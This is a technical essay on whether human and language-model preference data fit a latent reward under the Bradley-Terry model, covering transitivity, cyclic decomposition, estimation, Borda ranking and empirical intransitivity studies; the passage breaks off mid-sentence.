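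Shah and colleagues show this with an example about cars. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, so under any link the reward gap between cars 1 and 2 is larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both sides makes the gap between cars 1 and 3 larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4. Car 1 should therefore beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4, but in the example car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8 and car 2 always beats car 4.

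A simple rule could produce these choices. Suppose the cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Buyers always take a car that is better by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise they choose by comfort, with some noise. Of these choices, fuel economy decides the one between cars 2 and 4, and comfort decides the other three. Annotators who look at accuracy first, and at style only when two responses are about equally accurate, would choose in much the same way. The mismatch also persists in longer lists. Shah and colleagues proved that, for every number of items from four upwards, some strongly transitive tables remain at least a fixed average distance from every score model, whatever its link.

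Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that the majority preferences fit a ranking. The corrected typo from the previous section satisfies this condition but not strong stochastic transitivity. B+ is response B without its typo, and beats B with probability 0.99. To avoid ties, suppose B beats the quite different response C with probability 0.51, and B+ beats C with probability 0.52. The majority preferences give the ranking B+, B, C, but strong stochastic transitivity would require B+ to beat C with probability at least 0.99. No score model can therefore fit near-duplicates like these, even if a different curve replaces the sigmoid.

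Weakly transitive preferences are also harder to estimate than strongly transitive ones. Shah and colleagues considered a single comparison of each pair among n items. The best possible estimator recovers a strongly transitive table almost as accurately as a Bradley-Terry table, with an average squared error that shrinks roughly as 1/n. But this estimator searches through all possible rankings, which is impractical for long lists, and none of the faster methods they studied matches its accuracy on every strongly transitive table. Under weak transitivity alone, the worst-case error is almost as large as with no assumption at all.

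### Splitting a table into a reward and a cycle

A table that fails the additivity condition may still come close to having a reward, and there is a simple way to separate the part that a reward explains from the part that it cannot. Balduzzi and colleagues average each row of the score table, including the 0 that a response scores against itself:

r_i = (1/K) Σ_j s(i, j)

They then write every score as a reward difference plus a remainder:

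s(i, j) = (r_i − r_j) + c(i, j)

The reward differences form a Bradley-Terry table. The remainder c is the cyclic part. Each of its rows sums to zero, so a response's positive entries against some opponents are balanced by negative entries against others. Only one way of splitting the scores into reward differences and a remainder has these properties. The cyclic part is zero exactly when the scores add, meaning that for any responses i, j and k, the score of i over k equals the score of i over j plus the score of j over k.

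| Table | r_A, r_B, r_C | Remainder for A over B, B over C and C over A |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1, 0, −1 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.565, 0, −0.565 | 0.282 |
| Cyclic | 0, 0, 0 | 1.386 |

In the flat table, A's row is 0, 0.847 and 0.847, which averages 0.565. B's row averages 0 and C's averages −0.565. Used as rewards, these averages put A ahead of B by 0.565, which is 0.282 too little, and ahead of C by 1.130, which is 0.282 too much. The remainder is a cycle in which A has an edge of 0.282 over B, B over C and C over A. With three responses, the remainder for each pair is always a third of the loop sum. In the cyclic table, the rewards are all equal, so the remainder is the entire table.

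The two parts are orthogonal, so the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of the original scores. By this measure, the rewards account for eight ninths of the flat table and the cyclic part for one ninth. Jiang and colleagues, who brought the decomposition to ranking problems, showed that the reward part is the least-squares fit to the scores. Training a reward model minimises a different error and gives slightly different rewards. Jiang and colleagues treat a small cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A ranking with a large cyclic part can still be useful, because the inconsistency may be confined to close rivals. In their example, diners may have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet almost all prefer the second group to the first.

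As the flat table shows, a table can have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. The reward part can also rank responses differently from the annotators. Suppose that A beats both B and C with probability 0.6, while B beats C with probability 0.95. The annotators rank A first, but the row averages are 0.27 for A, 0.85 for B and −1.12 for C. B's large margin over C gives it the highest reward. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* describes the same fault in Elo ratings. Strong stochastic transitivity prevents this fault in the reward part, because a higher-ranked response then does at least as well in every column of the table and so has at least as high an average.

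The reward part also depends on which responses are in the table. If we add an exact copy of B to the cyclic table, A beats two opponents and loses to one. Its reward rises from 0 to 0.35 and C's falls to −0.35, although nobody's preferences have changed. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that adding copies of an opponent that an agent beats can also raise the agent's Elo rating. In a Bradley-Terry table, adding copies shifts every reward by the same amount, so the differences between rewards stay the same.

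A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so someone has to choose a distribution of responses to average over. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved that the decomposition still exists for an infinite table if we fix a probability distribution over the items it compares. A different distribution may give different rewards. Balduzzi et al. call the reward part "transitive", a stricter use of the word than in stochastic transitivity because it requires scores to be differences of ratings.

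The split can also start from P − 1/2 instead of the log-odds. On that scale the additive table has entries of 0.231, 0.231 and 0.381. The first two do not sum to the third, so even a perfect Bradley-Terry table would appear to have a cyclic part. Log-odds are the right scale for detecting a Bradley-Terry reward. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them for a language-model preference model with separate outputs for the two parts.

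### Data that guarantee a reward

Developers have a list of prompts, each with a winning and a losing response, but never see the preference probabilities themselves. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) looked for a property of such data that would guarantee a latent reward.

For a given prompt, let P(y, y′) be the probability that a record in the data has y as the winner and y′ as the loser. When the two responses meet, the odds that y wins are P(y, y′) / P(y′, y). Now suppose that winners and losers are independent given the prompt. Winners come from a distribution p₊, losers come from a distribution p₋, and knowing one response in a record gives no information about the other. Then P(y, y′) = p₊(y) p₋(y′), and the odds become

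P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) = [p₊(y) / p₋(y)] / [p₊(y′) / p₋(y′)]

This is a ratio of two strengths, which is the older form of the Bradley-Terry model. The latent reward is the logarithm of the strength:

r(y) = log( p₊(y) / p₋(y) )

For example, let A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the winners, and 20%, 30% and 50% of the losers. Their strengths are 3, 1 and 0.2. A beats B in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of records and loses to B in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so the odds are 3 to 1, which equals the ratio of their strengths. B is equally common among winners and losers, so its reward is 0.

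The converse holds only in part. If a table has a Bradley-Terry reward, Pukdee and colleagues show how to construct an independent dataset with the same table. Draw the losers from any distribution that includes every response, and draw the winners from the same distribution after multiplying each probability by e^(r(y)) and rescaling. For the additive table with uniformly drawn losers, this makes A, B and C 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the winners. The actual dataset need not look like that. Ordinarily a developer samples two responses from a policy π and an annotator picks one. If the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the probability of a record is proportional to

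π(y) π(y′) · e^(r(y)) / (e^(r(y)) + e^(r(y′)))

The denominator contains both rewards, so the expression generally does not split into separate factors for the winner and the loser. Winners and losers are therefore dependent even though a latent reward fits the table perfectly. Independence is enough to establish the Bradley-Terry model, but dependence in a dataset does not refute it.

Some kinds of dependence between winners and losers can still mean that no latent reward exists. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of winners made by editing losers. If every pair consists of a draft and its correction, and the correction always wins, the preference probability is 1, which no finite reward can match. Pooling data from different annotators can also create dependence. Suppose that winners and losers are independent within each of two groups of annotators, one that likes short answers and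 one that likes long ones. In the combined data, a short winner makes a long loser more likely, so independence fails, and the pooled data may have no latent reward. Standard statistical tests can check for independence in simple settings, but Pukdee and colleagues expect this to be difficult for data as complex as text.

Developers can also arrange independence on purpose by having a strong model write all the winners and a weak model write all the losers, each without seeing the other's response. The Bradley-Terry model then holds exactly, but the reward measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response. If the strong model opens its answers with a stock phrase that the weak model rarely uses, the phrase gets a high reward whether or not anyone likes it.

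## Estimating the reward, and what the estimate means when the model is wrong

A preference dataset contains winners and losers but no rewards. Developers estimate the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

### The loss and its gradient

Call the winner of a comparison y_w and the loser y_l. The Bradley-Terry model gives this outcome a probability of σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). If annotators choose independently, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise, to which each comparison contributes

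−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss on a comparison is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the winner's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes training with this loss as logistic regression on reward differences.

Lambert points out that maximising the average probability, rather than the average log-probability, gives a different answer. Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, and the model gives A a probability p of winning. The average probability of the recorded choices is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. The average log-probability is highest at the correct value, p = 0.7.

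Let Δ be the winner's reward minus the loser's. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so each comparison pushes Δ up with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. This force is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.12 when the winner is ahead by 2, 0.007 when it is ahead by 5, and 0.88 when it is behind by 2. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence therefore have little effect on training. If an annotator mislabels an obvious pair, however, that comparison has nearly the largest effect any comparison can have.

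If one response wins 7 of 10 comparisons, each win pushes the estimated gap Δ up with force 1 − σ(Δ), and each loss pushes it down with force σ(Δ). The forces balance when σ(Δ) = 0.7, so the estimated gap is log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. With only ten comparisons, the standard error is about 0.69, so gaps from −0.5 to 2.2 are compatible with the data. A thousand comparisons with the same win rate would shrink the standard error to 0.07.

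If A wins all ten comparisons, increasing the gap always lowers the loss, so the estimated gap is infinite.

### When the estimate is finite

In 1957 L. R. Ford gave the exact condition for a finite estimate, and Fang and colleagues restate it. Whichever way we divide the responses into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. If this holds, the maximum-likelihood rewards are finite, and unique once we fix the zero point. Otherwise no finite estimate exists.

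Suppose A beats B in 7 comparisons out of 10, and B beats C in all 10. C has never won, so its estimated reward falls without limit. A single win for C over either of the others would make all three estimates finite. More generally, the condition requires a chain of wins from every response to every other, so the data must contain upsets. Perfectly consistent annotators would produce infinite rewards, because reward is measured in units of annotators' noise.

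RLHF data almost never meet Ford's condition. If a prompt has only one comparison, one of its two responses never loses. The rankings in InstructGPT's data don't help, because when a single ranking is split into pairs, the top response never loses either. If every response had its own free reward, no prompt with only a single comparison or ranking would have a finite estimate.

One solution is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large rewards. With a penalty of (λ/2)(r_A² + r_B²) on the total loss, ten wins out of ten give a gap of 3.9 when λ = 0.1 and 2.1 when λ = 1. A Bayesian prior on the rewards has the same effect. Both methods always give a finite estimate, but in this example the annotators' choices show only that the gap is large, and the developer's choice of λ determines its estimated size.

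The other solution is to compute all the rewards with one network. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that uses the Bradley-Terry model to rank language models. At the time, it had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 per model. Estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N random comparisons, but a reward-modelling dataset typically has only N/2 comparisons for N responses. A network makes up for this shortage by computing rewards from features of the text, so a comparison between two responses also changes the rewards of similar responses, including ones that no annotator has judged.

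When the reward model is a neural network, the estimate is finite only if no setting of the weights orders every training pair correctly. Otherwise, scaling up all the rewards keeps lowering the loss. Large networks can often memorise their training data, so developers stop training early, usually after one pass through the data, according to Lambert. The size of the fitted reward gaps therefore depends partly on when training stopped. The InstructGPT team found that their model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs from each ranking into the dataset separately, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

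### Which comparisons teach the most

According to Pukdee and colleagues, the amount of data needed depends on two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin is the true reward gap between two responses. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, the model still ranks the responses correctly, so a rougher estimate is enough when the margin is wide.

Connectivity measures how well the comparisons determine the reward gaps between responses that nobody compared directly. Two candidate reward functions, f and g, may disagree about the gaps in the compared pairs. The connectivity κ is the smallest ratio, across all choices of f and g, of their average squared disagreement about those gaps to the variance of f − g over the responses of interest. If κ is close to zero, two reward functions can agree on nearly all the data and still disagree widely elsewhere.

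For a table with a separate reward for each response, κ depends only on how often annotators compare each pair. With three responses and equal numbers of comparisons for all pairs, κ is 3. If annotators skip the A–C pair and split their comparisons equally between A–B and B–C, κ halves to 1.5. If 99% of the comparisons are A–B and the rest are B–C, κ falls to 0.04, because C's reward then depends on very few judgements. The pattern of comparisons matters more for longer lists. With ten responses, κ is 2.2 if annotators compare all pairs equally, but 0.11 if they compare only neighbours in a chain.

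Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of response pairs that the fitted model orders correctly. For any threshold m,

accuracy ≥ Pr(true gap ≥ m) − C / (m² κ)

C falls as more comparisons are collected and rises with the flexibility of the model. The bound assumes that a latent reward exists and that the network can represent it. If the rewards differ by at least 0.5 in 90% of pairs and C/κ is 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is 70%. Halving the connectivity κ lowers the guarantee to 50%.

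Wide margins make the reward gap harder to estimate accurately, an effect included in C. A small error in the preference probability p produces an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the reward gap. Mistaking 0.50 for 0.51 changes the gap by 0.04, but mistaking 0.98 for 0.99 changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses with fairly similar rewards. That advice suits a developer who needs accurate gaps, but lopsided pairs are easier for one who needs only the right order.

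Sun and colleagues also proved that a network's estimated reward gaps converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided the true reward is a smooth function of known text features. The guaranteed convergence is very slow for realistic networks. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features and s grows with the smoothness of the reward. With 2,048 features and s = 10, ten times as much data lowers the bound by about 1%. Reward models clearly learn faster than that in practice, and the theorem does not explain why.

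Pukdee and colleagues tested the effects of margin and connectivity on artificial data with 16 items and a known reward. Spacing the rewards evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy substantially when data were scarce, mostly by raising it on the closest pairs. They then varied how good the losing responses were. Connectivity was about 4 when the losers were close to a random sample, but fell to 0.03 when they were nearly all terrible and 0.006 when they were nearly all excellent. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide.

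They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following tasks. The test labels came from another reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
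| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest margins but yields higher accuracy than the two safety-focused datasets. This fits the theory, because SHP's comparisons cover the test material better. However, there are only four datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity but not the lowest accuracy, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data.

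### The nearest table that has a reward

So far we have assumed that the annotators' preferences come from a latent reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading the Bradley-Terry model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". The loss determines what kind of approximation it is.

Take one pair, with a true preference probability of p and a predicted probability of q. The average loss on that pair is

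−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the annotators' choices, which no reward model can change. The rest of the loss is the KL divergence from the prediction to the truth, which policy training also uses to measure distance from the reference policy. Averaging over the data weights each pair by how often annotators compared it. Pukdee and colleagues therefore describe training as a projection. If the true table has a latent reward, meaning that its log-odds add, the loss is lowest at that reward. Otherwise, the loss is lowest at the Bradley-Terry table with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the compared pairs.

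At the minimum, the gradient for each response is zero, so the total number of comparisons the model predicts a response will win equals the number it actually wins. The model's predictions for individual pairs may be badly wrong, as long as the errors cancel in these totals.

In the cyclic table, A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.8, and A beats C with probability 0.2. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model fits these totals by giving all three responses the same reward, so it predicts 0.5 for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as if the annotators had flipped coins. A model that could represent the cycle would reach a loss of 0.50. Indifferent annotators and annotators with firm but cyclic preferences produce the same Bradley-Terry loss, but asking about the same pair repeatedly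 would tell them apart.

Suppose that nobody compares A with C. The model fits the other two pairs perfectly, with a reward gap of 1.39 each, and infers a gap of 2.77 between A and C. That makes P(A ≻ C) 0.94, when the true probability is 0.2. The training data contain no sign of the error. The next table shows what happens as the share of A–C comparisons varies, with the rest split equally between A–B and B–C.

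| Share of comparisons that are A–C | Fitted P(A ≻ B) | Fitted P(A ≻ C) | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.94 | A |
| One tenth | 0.67 | 0.80 | A |
| One third | 0.50 | 0.50 | All equal |
| One half | 0.44 | 0.38 | C |
| *True probabilities* | *0.80* | *0.20* | *No latent reward* |

The annotators' preferences are the same in every row, so the choice of which pairs to compare determines which response the model ranks best. Whoever chose the pairs probably didn't realize this. Even when a tenth of the data directly contradict the model about A and C, it predicts the wrong preference between them with 80% confidence.

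A cycle can also leave the rewards unchanged. Pukdee and colleagues started from artificial preferences that had a latent reward and added three-way cycles that did not alter any response's total wins. They trained models on samples from both versions. With 131,072 comparisons, the two sets of models learned rewards that were within 0.1 of each other on average. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points on the original preferences and 6.6 on the cyclic ones. More data would not remove most of that extra error, because no reward can represent the cycles.

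### Fitted rewards rank by average win rate

When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score, which is a response's average probability of beating the other responses. This holds even if no latent reward fits the annotators' preferences. The fitted model reproduces each response's total wins, and therefore its Borda score. In a Bradley-Terry model, a response with a higher reward does better against every opponent, so it also has a higher Borda score.

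A response can win every direct contest without having the highest Borda score. In the earlier example, A narrowly beats both rivals, but B beats C 95% of the time. A's Borda score is therefore 0.60 and B's is 0.675, so the reward model ranks B first.

Developers usually sample pairs of responses from a policy instead of comparing all possible responses equally. The argument still works if both responses in a pair come independently from the same policy and the network is flexible enough to fit every response's win rate, but opponents are weighted by how often the policy produces them. The reward then orders responses by their chance of beating a response sampled at random from that policy. Sampling from a different policy can change the order, even with the same annotators, unless their preferences follow a latent reward.

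Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used the Borda result to analyze what happens when annotators' choices depend on information that the reward model cannot observe. They call this information hidden context, and it may be the annotator's identity, the date, or the instructions for that batch of data. For example, one Anthropic dataset combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the mixture receives no indication of which goal an annotator had in mind. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training, with random pairs and unlimited data, ranks responses by their Borda score averaged over the hidden context.

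Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms students who need the grant.

Suppose, for example, that 80% of users prefer an essay tip to information about the grant by 1 unit of utility, while 20% prefer the grant information by 10 units. The grant information is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But if each user picks the response they prefer, the tip wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that regression on the users' utilities would instead converge to the average utility. This would require ratings on a scale that means the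 same thing to everyone.

Adding other responses can reverse the result. Suppose there are ten responses, and the high-income users rank the tip first and the grant information second, while the low-income users rank the grant information first and the tip last. The tip's Borda score is 0.8. The grant information beats eight of the nine other responses among the high-income users, who make up 80% of users, and all nine among the rest. Its score is 0.91, so it gets the higher reward. The extra responses let the low-income users show how strongly they object to the tip. Borda scores therefore do not always favour the majority, but the outcome can depend on which other responses are in the data.

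It also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the ten-response example, the high-income users could put the grant information last in every comparison and cut its score from 0.91 to 0.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive and, as a partial remedy, train models that output a distribution of possible scores for each response, so that a wide spread can reveal hidden disagreement. On the Anthropic data, this identified cases where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Penalising responses with a wide spread made the model much less likely to prefer answers that complied with harmful requests.

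### Is the order enough?

Developers may not need the Bradley-Terry model if only the order of the rewards matters. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model has to rank responses correctly but does not have to predict preference probabilities. Any strictly increasing function of the true reward would select the same best response. They call correct ranking "order consistency" and note that Bradley-Terry training is only one way to achieve it.

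Their alternative splits every comparison into two examples, one response labelled as a winner and the other as a loser. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from a single response, and the log-odds of winning serve as the reward. Because the classifier's input doesn't include the opposing response, it estimates the average chance of winning, which is again the Borda score. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it would therefore rank the responses to each prompt in the same order as a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same randomly sampled pairs. Any difference in ranking quality must come from limited data or networks that aren't flexible enough.

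Sun and colleagues looked for such differences in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two Anthropic datasets. They simulated human annotators with existing reward models, adding sigmoid noise to produce error rates from 5% to 38%. They then trained small models on fixed features of the text, used each one to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and scored the pick with the simulated annotator's true reward. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

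They also tried comparing responses to different prompts. On average, these differ more in reward than responses to the same prompt, so annotators with this kind of noise make fewer mistakes. Cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. In principle, they could also settle the arbitrary zero point of each prompt. But the simulated annotators only had to compare two numbers, so the experiments cannot show how well people would judge whether a poem is better as a poem than a piece of code is as code.

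The simulated preferences all came from a latent reward, so the experiments also don't test what happens when no such reward exists. Picking the best of 500 responses depends only on the order of their estimated rewards, so this test could not have detected harm from distorted gaps between those rewards.

The order of the rewards is enough for picking the best of several responses to one prompt, or for fine-tuning a model on the top-scoring response to each prompt. Benchmarks that count how often a reward model agrees with annotators also measure only this order.

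Policy training with a KL penalty depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order, because it weighs reward against distance from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy answers "yes" half the time and β is 1. If "yes" has a reward 1 higher than "no", the best policy says "yes" 73% of the time. If the gap is 3, the best policy says it 95% of the time, even though the order of the two answers hasn't changed. The classifier changes the gaps. For responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, it gives scores of 1.42, 0 and −1.42, which stretches both gaps by 42%. A developer could cancel that by raising β. But for true rewards of 5, 1 and 0, the classifier stretches the larger gap by 22% and the smaller one by 32%, so no single β corrects both.

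Even without a penalty, the gaps between rewards matter whenever a policy has to trade off some prompts against others. A change that improves answers to medical questions may make poems worse, and whether average reward goes up depends on how much each reward changes. The gaps also matter when developers average the scores of several reward models, or add a learned reward to a score from a program that checks the answer. Selecting the best responses across a whole dataset also depends on the offsets between prompts, which the order and gaps within each prompt don't determine.

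A Bradley-Terry model's reward gaps are not fully reliable either, since label errors, regularisation and early stopping all change them. Tuning β by trial and error can correct an overall change of scale, but not one that varies between prompts. Still, if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, its gaps converge to the right values as data accumulate, while the classifier's generally do not.

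## Do real preferences fit a latent reward?

People who call human preferences intransitive may mean that one person's choices form a cycle, or that a group's pooled choices do. The Bradley-Terry model can also fail when choices fit a ranking but their probabilities don't follow the model's sigmoid. Rewards can't represent a cycle because it has no consistent ranking, but if only the probabilities differ from the sigmoid, the error may be limited to the gaps between rewards.

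### How consistent people produce a cycle

Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose annotators fall into three equal groups, each with its own ranking of responses A, B and C.

| Group's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| *Majority* | *A (2/3)* | *B (2/3)* | *C (2/3)* |

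Each majority preference has log-odds of 0.69. They sum to 2.08 around the loop, where a latent reward would require zero.

The strength of such a cycle is limited. Nobody with a ranking can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so each person agrees with at most two of these preferences, and the three pooled probabilities sum to at most 2. Condorcet's groups reach that limit. The three probabilities of 0.8 in the earlier cyclic table sum to 2.4, so no mixture of consistent people could produce it. Bradley-Terry noise doesn't change the limit, because the noisy values a person perceives still put the responses in some order on each occasion.

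Noise makes the cycle harder to detect. Suppose every annotator gives rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to their first, second and third choices, and chooses between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The majorities shrink from 66.7% to 52.7%, and it would take roughly 2,700 comparisons of each pair to distinguish that from an even split. Although every annotator has a clear favourite, a reward model that scored all three responses equally would predict the preference rate for each pair with an error of less than three percentage points.

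If three people each rank three responses at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 1 in 18. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a proof that, even with three annotators, this chance approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites the same work as a reason to consider reward-based training "statistically fragile". But real annotators don't rank at random. If they all agree on which responses are good and which are bad, a cycle can form among the good ones or among the bad ones, but it can't include both.

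### Whether one person's choices cycle

The psychologist Amos Tversky described a sensible-looking rule that makes one person choose in a cycle. Say an employer scores applicants on intelligence and experience. A scores 2 and 6, B 3 and 4, and C 4 and 2. The employer considers a one-point gap in intelligence too small to trust, so picks the applicant with more experience. If the gap is wider, the employer picks the more intelligent applicant. The employer therefore picks A over B and B over C for experience, but C over A for intelligence.

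Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to trigger this rule. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 for gamble a to 11/24 for gamble e, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw each chance only as a sector of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, but their prizes were easy to compare. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices already leaned towards the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each judged every pair 20 times.

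The majority choices of six participants fitted no ranking, and the violation was significant for five of them in Tversky's test. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another participant described using almost exactly the predicted rule. When asked whether the rule might produce intransitive choices, the participant replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

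In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test, and their corrected version left only one significant violation of transitivity, according to Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) in *Violations of transitive preference*. More accurate methods now give three.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, raised the more basic objection that a person's majority choices can cycle even if the person never holds cyclic preferences. In their example, a student repeatedly offers an adviser two places to meet, and the adviser always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three buildings, and the distances from them give Condorcet's three rankings. Over many meetings, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

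They therefore tested whether each person's choices could have come from rankings that may change from one occasion to the next. For up to five options, this is possible exactly when, for any three options A, B and C, the probabilities of picking A over B, B over C, and C over A sum to at most 2. Choices can fail this condition without forming a cycle. For example, someone who picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each must pick A over C at least 80% of the time, so 70% would rule out changing rankings.

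Tversky's data look like much weaker evidence against transitive preferences by this standard. A ranking can agree with at most four of the five choices in the loop from a to e and back, so the five probabilities can sum to at most 4, even if a person's ranking changes between choices. The participant described above had a total of 4.1, but with 20 choices per pair, the excess could easily be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation for only one of the eight participants. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices, both from the same student, violated the condition significantly, which is about as many as chance alone could produce.

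The dispute has since reopened. Ranyard and colleagues report Bayesian reanalyses that found strong evidence against changing rankings as an explanation for three of Tversky's participants, and for about a quarter of the participants in four replications. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) built lotteries around a paradox in which each option is likely to pay more than the next, and the last is likely to pay more than the first. For example, A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7, with equal chances. All three average $5, but A pays more than B in five of the nine combinations, and the same is true of B against C and C against A. Anyone who always picks whichever of two lotteries is more likely to pay more will choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern for such lotteries, even after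 they considered explanations based on noisy but transitive choice.

Some people's choices probably do cycle under the right conditions, but these researchers picked the options to produce cycles. We therefore can't use their results to estimate how often annotators cycle when they compare a chatbot's answers. Attributing cycles to changing rankings also does little to defend the latent reward. The adviser is perfectly consistent, yet no single set of rewards fits her pooled choices. A reward model could fit them only if its input included the day of the week.

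### What pooled comparisons hide

The earlier example of careless labelling showed that annotators who agree on a ranking can still produce a table that the Bradley-Terry model can't fit. A table can also fit the model perfectly when annotators disagree deeply. If half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, and three equal rewards fit exactly. The table would be the same if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B, or if everyone flipped a coin. A developer looking for a compromise would want B in the first population, where it is everyone's second choice, and A in the second. Separate comparisons by anonymous annotators could never show which population produced them.

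Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report more generally in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that when annotators differ, pairwise choices alone do not identify the distribution of their preferences, and developers need rankings of three or more responses. Recording who made each choice would also help, since one annotator's consistent choices across all three pairs of three responses give a ranking.

### Repeated choices by language models

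Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, so they can test its choices far more thoroughly than a person's. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit (from the Moral Machine experiment), which of two US cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings, and labeled the options with random letters.

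They first tested strong stochastic transitivity, under which a higher-ranked item does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. They measured how far triples of items violated this, then simulated 1,000 datasets in which the chance of winning depended only on the gap between two items' Borda scores. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real violations were significantly larger than the simulated ones. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

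Mixing different wordings and orders could produce such patterns, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test with both held fixed. The violations remained, but their size varied widely. The typical excess over the simulated shortfall was 0.09 in probability for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With this much data, even a trivial departure is statistically significant.

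Chawla and colleagues' test assumes that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, so their conclusion that no single set of scores can explain the choices, whatever the noise, is too strong. Shared noise, as in the earlier corrected-typo example, can violate strong stochastic transitivity even when each response has a single reward. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such correlated noise from multiple rankings.

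Their own explanation is that each language model contains several internally consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models:

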